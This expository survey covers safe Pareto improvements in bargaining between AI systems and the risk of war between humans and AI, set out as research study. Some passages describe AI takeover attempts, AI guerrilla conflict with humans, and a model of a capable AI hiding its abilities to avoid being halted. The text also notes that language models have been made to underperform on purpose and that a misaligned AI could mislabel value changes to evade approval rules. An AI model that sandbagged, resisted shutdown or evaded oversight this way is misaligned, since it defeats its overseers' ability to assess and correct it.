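Surrogate goals deal with threats. For incompatible demands, two sides can instead agree on what to do if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor they will build. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. They submit their bargaining programs to a central server at the same time. A's program demands a 50% share for A's values, whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's device goes off.

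Each AI could instead submit a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it does exactly what the original program would have done.
2. If so, it still makes its original demand.
3. If the demands clash, it proposes a less costly outcome and accepts that outcome if the other program proposes it too.

A still demands 50% and B 80%, so they fail to agree. But both programs then propose that each AI attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. If such a struggle gives each side a quarter of what it wants on average, and a doomsday device would leave both with nothing, both gain. If A had been willing to accept 20%, B would have got its 80% with either kind of program, so the change makes a difference only when bargaining fails.

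The result is still a war, so an SPI doesn't have to be the best outcome available. It also doesn't disarm anyone, because B would still use its device against a program that didn't renegotiate.

In a simulated conflict, the parties replace the war with a simulation whose result they have promised to honour. In the first example of bargaining over a prize, a real war gives A 0.5 and B 0.3 on average. If the loser of an accurate simulation hands over the prize, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4, because neither suffers losses from fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent, along with "counting coup", in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. As with the lottery over an indivisible prize, the loser must be unable to start a real war afterwards. The parties also have to give the simulation accurate information about their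 strength, which they may prefer to hide.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe renegotiation as mapping each wasteful outcome to one that is better for both parties. In their meeting example, two stubborn assistants could fall back on slot 3 when their choices clash. But slots 1 and 2 are also better for both principals than no meeting, and the principals have different favourites. If each assistant proposes only its own principal's favourite, the proposals don't match and there is still no meeting. Choosing among SPIs can therefore become another bargaining problem, although the parties have already ruled out anything worse than their original conflict.

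### Giving delegates different instructions

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea of an SPI. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, Alice or Bob, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only a political leader. If both send armies to demand the desert, there is a devastating war, but if both send only their leaders, conflicting demands do no harm.

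By default, each parliament would tell its delegate to do whatever is best for the country. Alice and Bob would both raise armies, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one. They might then both demand the desert, and the parliaments have no idea how likely that is.

The parliaments could instead forbid armies and tell the delegates to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with Aliceland's listed first.

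| Delegates' choices | By default, with armies | Under the new instructions, as the delegates value it | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions are an SPI if two assumptions hold. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that gives a lower payoff than some other action whatever the opponent does. Going without an army is dominated in the original game, so removing that option doesn't change how the delegates play. The second is that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions turns one into the other, apart from a change in the scale or starting point of each player's payoffs.

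The delegates treat the new game as the original contest with different labels. If they would have fought a war, they now both demand the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got in the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(Γ) for the unknown outcome when delegates play a game Γ. A new game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if every original player certainly gets at least as much from Π(Γˢ) as from Π(Γ).

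The imaginary penalty of −5 is necessary because if the delegates acted on the true value of a clash, which is 1 to each country, both would always demand the desert, since demanding would be better whatever the other did. Each country would be sure of 1, but a country that would have won the desert under default play would get 1 instead of 2.

Both parliaments must also make their instructions public and binding, and each set must apply only if the other parliament gives matching instructions. Otherwise one country could send an army against a neighbour that had promised not to raise one.

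*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes that game theorists have long discussed both assumptions. Both assumptions are much weaker than a prediction of who will win, but the second depends on the delegates obeying their instructions. A delegate that cared about the country's real payoffs would see that a clash between leaders is harmless and would demand the desert every time.

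Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot has an incentive to steal, so the second tightly controls access, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second no longer has to guard the resource, and both owners can gain.

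Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether an SPI of this kind exists is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast for large games. The problem becomes much easier if the parties can invent new actions and decide which mix of real outcomes each combination of actions will stand for.

### A token game in full

Outsiders can rarely check how a delegate values an outcome, especially if the delegate is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce these promises.

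In a token game, the players first agree how to translate every combination of symbolic actions into real actions. They then write down their symbolic actions and reveal them at the same time. They can play the game themselves, without using delegates or changing their goals.

The later paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, from 2026, works through a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra action, conceding:

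| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B always gets 0 by conceding and at least 1 by swerving, so by default B never concedes and the players play ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and no outcome of ordinary Chicken has a total above 6.

Even so, no fixed deal can satisfy two players who each expect to win 5. They can still agree to a token game in which every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, as follows:

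| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

In the first row, the average payoff is 5/12 × −9 + 7/12 × 3 = −2. The players would need a random number that both trust, such as a public lottery result or a cryptographic coin toss. In each of the other rows, conceding gives 8 to A and 0 to B, and the payment produces the agreed division.

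Neither player does worse in any row. Their strategic problem also stays the same, because both players' payoffs change by the same linear formula. In the token game, daring gives an average payoff of 5 − 7q and swerving gives 4 − q, where q is the chance that the other player dares. These are equal at q = 1/6, as in the original game. If both players dare with that probability, the risk of a crash falls from about 2.8% to about 1.2%, and each player's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

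The risk can't fall to zero under a formula of this kind. Suppose v becomes mv + b for both players. A player who would have won 5 must still get at least 5, so 5m + b ≥ 5. When both swerve, each gets 3m + b, and the total can't exceed 8, so 3m + b ≤ 4. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives m ≥ 0.5. Together with 3m + b ≤ 4, this means the payoff when both dare, −9m + b, is at most −2. The losers of the original game can gain, but the players have to keep some of the danger so that daring doesn't become more attractive.

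Token games don't always need payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives the example of two countries disputing a sea passage that has opened because of melting ice. Each can claim all or part of it, by sending a navy or by making an announcement. By default they would claim only the disputed part, and a clash between navies would give each −10. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The token game changes v to 0.6v + 2, so the loser gets 2 and the winner still gets 5. To produce these payoffs, the countries randomise between two outcomes worth 8 to one of them and −1 to the other, choosing the one that favours the winner two times in three. (By this formula, a clash would be worth −4 to each country. The paper's table has −5.5, which seems to be a slip.)

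### When a token game can help

Whether a token game can be an SPI depends mainly on which efficient outcomes remain after the players discard dominated actions. An outcome is efficient if no combination of actions in the full game, including random mixtures, would make one player better off without hurting the other. Any SPI has to leave such an outcome unchanged. But a straight-line formula that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so a plain token game can't help in a two-player game if two remaining outcomes with different payoffs are efficient. If no remaining outcome is efficient, some token game always helps. If exactly one payoff pair is efficient, the answer depends on whether it contains each player's best or worst payoff.

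Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper adds three kinds of commitment. The first is to destroy some of one's own payoff, which economists call burning money. Suppose one outcome is worth 4 to A and 0 to B, and an SPI has to raise A's payoff to 5 while leaving B's at 0. If the only outcome that gives A 5 also gives B 5, they can still use it if B has promised to burn 5. In two-player games, burning works if no remaining outcome is efficient, or if exactly one payoff pair is efficient and it gives some player the best of several possible payoffs. Where a plain token game fails, though, burning can help only one of the players.

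Payments are more powerful, because the players can use whichever actions produce the largest total and then divide it. An SPI with payments exists whenever none of the remaining outcomes has the highest total in the full game, as in Chicken with Concede. If some of them do, an SPI exists only if at least one player meets all these conditions:

- The player gets the same payoff in every remaining outcome that has the highest total.
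- This is the player's best or worst payoff among the remaining outcomes.
- The player has at least one other possible payoff.

Ordinary Chicken fails the test. Three of its outcomes have the highest total payoff, 6, and each player gets 5, 3 or 1 depending on which occurs. But if A gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while B swerves, that outcome alone has the highest total, 7. The players can then change each of A's payoffs v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leave B's as they were, so B neither gains nor loses. A still gets 6 for winning, but gets 2 instead of 1 for losing and −6 instead of −9 when both dare.

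Even ordinary Chicken has an SPI if an outsider is willing to bet. The two drivers agree that, whatever their tokens, they will actually play an outcome whose payoffs total 6, such as both swerving. Payments then give each driver the payoff that the tokens would have brought in the original game. For example, if both tokens are "dare", each driver should end up with −9. They both swerve, which gives each of them 3, and each then pays 12 to whoever owns a security that the drivers sold in advance.

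The security requires the drivers to pay its buyer 24 if both tokens are "dare" and nothing otherwise. If the buyer expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, both will dare one time in 36, and a fair price is 24/36 = 2/3. The drivers split this equally, which raises each one's average payoff from 8/3 to 3. Their combined average is then 6, the most the game can provide, and no cars crash.

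Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer thinks every remaining outcome is possible and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless every remaining outcome has the same total and no discarded outcome has a higher one. But selling the security must not change how the drivers play. They must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to dare. The buyer, who profits when both dare, must have no influence over them. The drivers shouldn't learn the price before they play, because it might reveal what the buyer expects. If nobody will buy the security, two separate groups of players could exchange their securities.

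These results assume that players can transfer payoffs without loss or limit. That may be reasonable for firms in a commercial dispute. But in a dispute over national survival, there may be nothing either side could give up that would hurt it as much as the war would have, and a state that "lost" a token war would have a strong reason not to hand anything over.

A computer can find the best token game fairly easily, even when burning or payments are allowed. By contrast, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether players can achieve a safe Pareto improvement just by promising not to use certain actions.

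Agents that can prove what they would have done by default don't need these devices. They can commit to replacing each wasteful outcome directly, as renegotiation programs do, and an SPI exists whenever one of the remaining outcomes is wasteful. In ordinary Chicken, two drivers who could prove that they would both have dared could both swerve instead. This requires much more transparency than a token game, and each driver might dare more often if they expect a crash to be replaced this way.

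### How often random games allow an SPI

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each method, they looked for the SPI that most increased the players' total payoff, assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely. They left out the method with outside bettors because their theorems already show that it nearly always works.

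The average gains below include games with no SPI, which count as zero. The last column gives the share of games in which both players can gain.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain | Both can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 | 7.5% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 10.1% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 8.0% |
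| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 13.3% |
| New instructions to delegates | 6.4% | 0.042 | 6.4% |
| The same, with copies of actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 7.4% |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 12.1% |

(With copies of actions, delegates can treat several versions of one real action as different choices.)

Token games with payments work in far more games than the other methods, but in about 71% of those games only one player can gain. If both players must gain, they work in 13.3% of games, only slightly more than new instructions with payments. A player who gains nothing has no reason to object to the arrangement, but also has little reason to do the work of setting it up.

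The results also depend on which actions the players will rule out. Under a stronger assumption called mixed dominance, players also discard an action if some random mixture of other actions does better on average whatever the opponent does. For example, suppose one action always pays 1, a second pays 3 or 0 depending on the opponent's move, and a third pays 0 or 3 in the same two cases. Choosing evenly at random between the second and third pays 1.5 on average in both cases, so players discard the first. This assumption raised the share of games with an SPI by 11.3% to 53.4% in relative terms, according to the paper's main text (the appendix gives the upper figure as 54.1%). For plain token games, the share rose from 9.0% to 13.5%.

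Payments also make it harder to choose among SPIs, because the players can use them to redistribute the gains. In games where both players could gain, they had different favourite SPIs about 39% of the time with plain token games and 63% with payments. When they disagreed and one player got its favourite, the other received on average 15% of its largest possible gain with plain token games and 9% with payments. The choice was easiest when players could give their delegates new instructions but couldn't make payments. They almost always had the same favourite, and when they didn't, the one who gave way still received 46% of its largest possible gain. Adding payments reduced that share to 7%.

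These percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they don't estimate how many real conflicts have an SPI. Payoffs in a random game are unrelated, whereas in a real dispute one side's gain is usually the other's loss, and a clash between two stubborn parties is bad for both. Parties can also look for new options, such as leaving their armies at home, that a random game would include only by chance. Larger random games have fewer dominated actions, which makes most of these methods less likely to find an SPI, but nothing suggests that complicated disputes between states or AI systems follow the same pattern.

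The average gains may also be a poor guide to what is at stake. Every payoff in these games lies between 0 and 1, so no outcome resembles a catastrophic war. An SPI that applied in very few conflicts could still be extremely valuable if those conflicts would otherwise end in disaster. The experiment also assumes that both players know all the payoffs and keep every promise.

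## Whether each party would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

By definition, an SPI leaves no party worse off than under the original bargaining policies. A party might still refuse one, because the definition holds those policies fixed, and the other parties may change theirs once they know an SPI is available. DiGiovanni lists three worries: that other participants will bargain harder, that non-participants will bargain harder, and that the parties will insist on different SPIs.

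### Cheaper failure and higher demands

Suppose A and B are dividing a resource. A makes a demand, and B accepts or refuses. B will certainly accept a demand for 50%, and A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would accept a demand for 60%. If B refuses, they fight, which leaves each with 10%. Demanding 60% gives A an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45%, so A demands 50%.

Now suppose they agree to replace the fight with a simulated conflict that leaves each with 30%. Demanding 60% now gives A an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51%, so A raises its demand. B, which would have got 50% without the SPI, now gets 40% by giving in or 30% by refusing. The SPI would have hurt neither party at any fixed demand, but B is worse off because the SPI led A to demand more.

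Economists call this moral hazard, as when people who have insurance take less care. If B foresees it, B will refuse the SPI.

Baumann modelled a similar effect for threats. Suppose that if a threat is carried out, the target loses T and the threatener loses C, and that α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the target pays α(T − C)/2. If α is 0.5, a surrogate goal that lowers C by 0.4 without changing T raises the payment by 0.1.

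### Participation and foreknowledge independence

A could reassure B by showing that A's demand doesn't depend on whether B accepts the SPI, a property called participation independence. In the example, A would demand 50% if B refused the SPI, so it must also demand 50% if B accepts, which means B loses nothing by accepting.

But A may have to fix its demand before it knows what B will do. Suppose A is 90% sure that B will take part. Failure then leaves A with 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28% on average, so demanding 60% is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 28 = 50.4%, and A commits to that demand. If B stays out, A still demands 60%, so A satisfies participation independence. Yet if A had known that B would stay out, it would have demanded only 50%.

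A therefore violates foreknowledge independence, which requires a party whose counterpart does not take part to make the same demands it would have made had it known this beforehand. Without any prospect of an SPI, A and B would always have settled, but now there is a 30% chance of a real fight if B stays out.

DiGiovanni leaves open which of these properties a counterpart would insist on. Participation independence is easy to justify because it ensures that accepting an SPI doesn't worsen one's bargaining position. Foreknowledge independence protects parties that never use SPIs, but nobody has yet given a precise argument that counterparts should require it. Foreknowledge independence may also be harder to satisfy. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped introduce SPIs, points out that someone who expects an AI with a surrogate goal to manage their resources in 20 years might make many decisions differently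 in the meantime, including how to train it.

Neither property prevents a party that doesn't use SPIs from bargaining harder against those that do. For example, it might take A's interest in SPIs as a sign that A fears conflict. A therefore also needs a reason to expect that others won't react this way.

### Why renegotiating need not cost anything

DiGiovanni and colleagues identified conditions under which each player in a program game would choose to renegotiate. The players submit their programs at the same time, and each picks the program it expects to do best, given its beliefs about the others' programs. These beliefs may be wrong, so the result also covers players who misjudge each other and end up in conflict.

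Suppose a player replaces its original program with one that proposes a particular better outcome after a clash. There are three possibilities:

- The other program doesn't renegotiate. The new program then acts like the original, and the player gets the same payoff as before, provided the other program doesn't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
- The other program proposes a different outcome. Both fall back on what their original programs would have done, so again nothing changes.
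- The proposals match, and neither player does worse than before.

The player therefore loses nothing by switching and may gain. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation, and that they renegotiate when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff.

But the proposals may not match, as when the two meeting assistants each propose their own principal's favourite slot. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem.

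### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program accept a whole set of outcomes:

1. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their original policies.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. Every outcome on the list must be at least as good for both players as the original result.
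3. If the lists overlap, a rule known to both players picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both. If they don't overlap, the original result stands.

The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can get the same outcome under any rule by adjusting their lists.

A player's Pareto meet minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the principals get (3, 1) from slot 1, (1, 3) from slot 2 and (1, 1) from slot 3. If the assistants can also choose between slots at random, the efficient outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so each principal's minimum is 1, which is what it would get by conceding completely.

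Each program now adds some outcomes to its list that raise the other player's payoff to this minimum but no higher. If the other player would already have got more than the minimum, the added outcomes leave its payoff unchanged. When the original programs fail to arrange a meeting, the first assistant adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the second adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Both lists now include (1, 1), so the principals can at least meet in slot 3, even if each assistant insisted on its own principal's favourite slot.

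A more generous list could leave the first principal worse off. Suppose the first assistant also listed a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each principal. A second assistant that would have accepted slot 1 might then refuse it to get the coin toss. Slot 3 doesn't create this incentive, because it gives the second principal no more than slot 1 does.

The lists also have to depend on the other program. Suppose the assistants would otherwise have agreed on an even chance between slot 1 and no meeting, which is worth 1.5 to the first principal and 0.5 to the second. If the first assistant always listed slot 3, the rule might choose that instead, and its principal would get only 1. The assistant should first check what it would have got without the addition. Here, it adds only outcomes worth at least 1.5 to its own principal and exactly 1 to the other.

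With this precaution, the additions can't hurt the player that makes them, as long as the other player doesn't respond by bargaining harder. Either the other program accepts none of the added outcomes and nothing changes, or it accepts some and both players end up at least as well off as before. When every player follows this reasoning, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes this as a guarantee that no player gets less than in its least preferred trade.

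The value of the guarantee depends on how bad the conflict would have been. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who swerves against a daring opponent gets 1, so two drivers who would have crashed and got −9 each are now sure of at least 1 on average. (If both hold out for 5, they may have to draw lots, with a one in six chance of a real crash and otherwise both swerving.)

The guarantee does not help in the first example of bargaining over a prize, where A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Handing over the whole prize is an efficient outcome that leaves a party with 0, so each party is guaranteed only 0, which is less than either expects from war. The theorem therefore protects parties against conflicts that are worse than surrender, which could include the most catastrophic ones, but it does not rule out ordinary wars.

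More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily improve the guarantee. If each player expects the other to give up nearly everything in the last round, each will offer very little in every round. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs can leave the players barely above their minimums, however many rounds there are.

### Testing the assumptions

The guarantee makes failure less harmful, so it can also encourage players to bargain harder. Suppose the second principal in the meeting example can accept the coin toss, worth 2, or hold out for slot 2 and get a payoff of 3 if the first principal gives way. If failure means no meeting, holding out is better only if the first principal's chance of giving way is above two-thirds. That chance only has to be above one half if failure means slot 3.

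DiGiovanni and colleagues assumed that players are certain their counterparts won't respond to an SPI by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni now says their program needs changing, because it offers the fallback even to a counterpart that has become more aggressive. A better program would offer it only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against SPI users. A counterpart that raised its demands would then lose the fallback that made higher demands attractive. This change looks straightforward, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

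It might also fail if counterparts ignore the details. Some agents may avoid studying others closely because they fear that this would make them easier to exploit. Such an agent might check only whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all and demand more from all those that do, in which case a carefully worded condition would not deter it.

The condition also requires each party to know what the other would have demanded without the SPI. In a program game, a party can learn this from the other's code, but that may be impossible with neural networks. Surrogate goals might avoid the problem. If A gives its AI a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, B may only need to check that A has done both. Whether this would be enough is an open question.

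The theorem also assumes that the players commit independently. Participation independence then holds automatically, because neither player can adjust its demands to the other's decision to take part. But if A can commit first and publish its program, it may choose one that puts pressure on B. A's willingness to renegotiate might also reveal private information. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but the researchers have yet to check this more precisely.

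### Oesterheld's justification gap

An SPI can be better than the default without being the best option available. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

In the earlier dispute over a desert, the SPI raised each country's payoff in a clash from −5 to 1. A country still got 2 if only it took the desert, 0 if only the other country did, and 1 if neither did. If Aliceland thinks the four outcomes are equally likely, its expected payoff is −0.5 without the SPI and 1 with it.

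But Aliceland could also announce that its army will take the desert whatever Bobbesia does. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that Bobbesia will back down, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. It would therefore reject the SPI, even though the SPI is certain to be no worse than the default.

Oesterheld has suggested that the parties adopt the SPI first and only then consider other commitments. Aliceland would give Alice the new instructions and let her decide whether to announce an unconditional demand. Since she treats a clash between leaders as if it were a war, she makes the same choice as she would with real armies. If she announces the demand and Bobbesia refuses to back down, the clash is harmless. Aliceland's expected payoff from making the demand is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, which is better than threatening a real war.

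DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by not relying on any particular default. A renegotiation program can start from any policy, including an order to seize the desert, and make only a failed negotiation less harmful. The parties may still refuse because of the three worries about how others will respond.

### Kovarik's objection

DiGiovanni relates foreknowledge independence to an objection by Vojtech Kovarik, who has also studied SPIs. Kovarik considers the usual framing unrealistic because it assumes that people choose their bargaining policies as though SPIs did not exist.

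Kovarik imagines a merchant whose caravan has to pass bandits. If the bandits use real weapons, the merchant gets 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists, so the caravan gives in. One SPI would be for the bandits to switch to harmless weapons and the caravan to treat these as real. The merchant would then get 4 if the caravan gives in and 9 if it resists. Once more than half of the bandits have switched, the merchant does better by telling the caravan always to resist. Bandits who foresee this and can commit first will keep their real weapons.

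This can happen even if the merchant is honest. Merchants may gradually come to prefer tougher drivers, or those who already employ tough drivers may earn more and expand. The bandits would find it hard to prove that SPIs had caused the change.

Oesterheld agrees that this can be a problem but thinks some situations avoid it. An agent that immediately changes its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals. In a single dispute, two clients could sign contracts that pay their lawyers according to the payoffs in the SPI. The lawyers would then have no reason to listen if their clients asked them to be more stubborn. But a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place.

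The merchant could also commit to working out what the caravan would do against real weapons and then doing that. Bandits would use harmless weapons only against merchants who had made this commitment. Kovarik accepts that this would work, but doesn't know how a person or institution could make such a commitment, because a world without SPIs might have developed very differently.

The objection is therefore strongest for governments and companies, which will make many decisions about their AI systems before any dispute begins. It is weaker for an AI that adopts an SPI early and makes all the relevant decisions afterwards.

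### How parties could lose the option

Timing matters because an early decision can remove the option or incentive to use an SPI later, a problem called SPI lock-out. For example, an AI might irrevocably order its successor to demand 60% of a resource and fight anyone who refuses, whatever they offer instead. The successor could not replace the fight with a simulated one, even if both sides preferred that. The original AI could have kept this option open by allowing its successor to settle a clash less destructively with a willing counterpart.

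A party could also keep the ability to use SPIs but give others a reason to refuse them. Suppose developers decide what their AI will demand and then give it a surrogate goal. The developers have nothing to lose from threats against that goal, so they might have inflated the demands. If the AI instead adopts the goal before setting its own demands, it has a reason not to inflate them, because it wants to avoid those threats.

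Some safety rules could have the same effect by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

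That exception would need careful wording, because an AI with bad goals might describe some other change as a surrogate goal or avoid contact with its overseers. It might also apply too late, since surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making other commitments. If so, the AI should ask for approval while people are still there to give it.

### Whether to leave the problem to AI systems

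Oesterheld thinks SPIs are worth studying because using them well may depend on details of an agent's design that developers would otherwise overlook. One could object that any AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophic conflict will also be clever enough to discover SPIs. Oesterheld has some sympathy for a related view, that researchers should concentrate on the foundations of decision theory and game theory. On this view, AI systems will use SPIs or something better without further help if researchers solve the foundational problems, and adding SPIs by hand won't work if they don't.

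DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but does not think this is certain enough to rely on. Progress in other abilities may not make AI systems careful about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. Humans or less capable systems could bind a more capable successor before it can choose for itself, as in a commitment race. Even if nothing rules SPIs out, the parties might adopt them only after a conflict has started.

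This is a good argument for avoiding irreversible commitments, but a weaker one for training AI systems to use a particular SPI now, since researchers still disagree about what makes an SPI acceptable to each side. DiGiovanni also warns that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large harmful side effects, such as making AI systems too slow to adopt commitments that would support SPIs.

The Center therefore asks AI developers only to preserve the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort, not to make expensive or far-reaching changes to training. Developers could include good material about SPIs in their training data and check that rules about values and commitments don't exclude SPIs by accident. The Center hopes to produce a short checklist of warning signs for AI systems and their overseers. It may drop the checklist if most of the risk turns out to come from something broader,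 such as a race to commit first.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discussed proposals for AI companies at a workshop in February 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Outside participants asked for clearer theory and for tests that look for unambiguously bad behaviour in AI models. The Center's April agenda includes such tests, further work on incentives, and preparations for using AI research assistants. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, so the Center is building a benchmark to find out which research tasks it can trust them with. It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning, which might also have harmful uses.

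The Center on Long-Term Risk says that a shortage of researchers is holding this work back. It planned a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find people it could hire.

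## Bargaining between humans and AI systems

Safe Pareto improvements change how two parties bargain, but humans and AI systems might fight before they have any settled way of bargaining. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AI systems, and argues that much of what keeps conflicts between human groups peaceful could be missing.

The argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Weaker systems would pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The AIs could go to war without a state of their own. They could coordinate through online polls and shared cryptocurrency, or fight a guerrilla war inside an existing country.

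### Three ways bargaining could fail

The first premise is that humans and AIs will disagree about who would win. If both are too confident, there may be no deal that satisfies both, as in Fearon's example of two players who are each certain of winning. Goldstein worries that many people will see AIs as docile and treat human victory as certain. If war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, humans who were certain of winning would accept no less than four fifths, and no deal would be possible if the AIs thought they had more than a one in four chance of winning.

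The AIs' strength would be unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and nobody can read an AI's plans directly from its network. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of land, with weapons that affect only one of them. But two equally unsure sides could still agree on the odds, so Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that bluffing may work better when there is so much doubt.

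The second premise is that AIs will keep getting stronger, possibly in sudden jumps, so humans cannot rely on them to honour today's terms later. Some bargains would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AIs, for example, while being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either. But as with strategically important territory, the parties might be able to negotiate over small, gradual changes.

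The third premise concerns how far a war would spread. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often limit conflict by relying on focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose, but AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating this symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

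### Which premises rest on evidence

There is good evidence that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Goldstein cites several studies that found systematic flaws in benchmarks, though the studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a further reason to distrust test results, which is that a capable AI may have an incentive to hide its ability. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, continuing to run is worth 10 to such an AI, and tests catch concealment 60% of the time. Hiding its ability is then worth 4 on average, so the AI will hide it if the drawbacks of doing so add up to less than 4.

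An AI that shares human goals would also hide its capabilities if it valued continuing to run, so concealment wouldn't show that an AI was hostile. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to let apparently weak ones run. Experimenters have already got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. Deliberate underperformance supports Goldstein's first premise better than flawed benchmarks do, because the AI would know something that humans do not.

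The claim that AIs and humans will interpret evidence differently is mostly conjecture. Language models learn from human writing, which might make their judgements more like ours than Goldstein expects.

The evidence for growing power is mixed. Researchers have found that language models improve predictably with more data and computation, over many orders of magnitude, but they measured only how well the models predict text. Goldstein's objection to benchmarks applies here too, since neither a steady improvement in prediction nor a sudden jump in a test score measures how much an AI's chance of winning a war has changed. AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, but the claim that this will lead to an exponential rise in military power is still conjecture.

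History supports the claim that focal points help human enemies limit wars. The claim that humans and AIs would lack focal points is a guess about AIs that do not yet exist, and Goldstein's proposed price list suggests that some such focal points could be created.

### Peace on worse terms

Even if humans and AIs never fought, humans could end up worse off than they were before AI. A peaceful deal has to give each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. For humans, this could be less than they have now, because AIs might outbid them for land and energy or take these by force. *Human-AI Mutualism* uses a simple model to ask when both sides would gain from their relationship. It makes these assumptions:

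- Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources.
- Humans need a share h to be as well off as before AI. This is less than 1 because AI makes resources more productive. In the paper's main illustration, h is one third.
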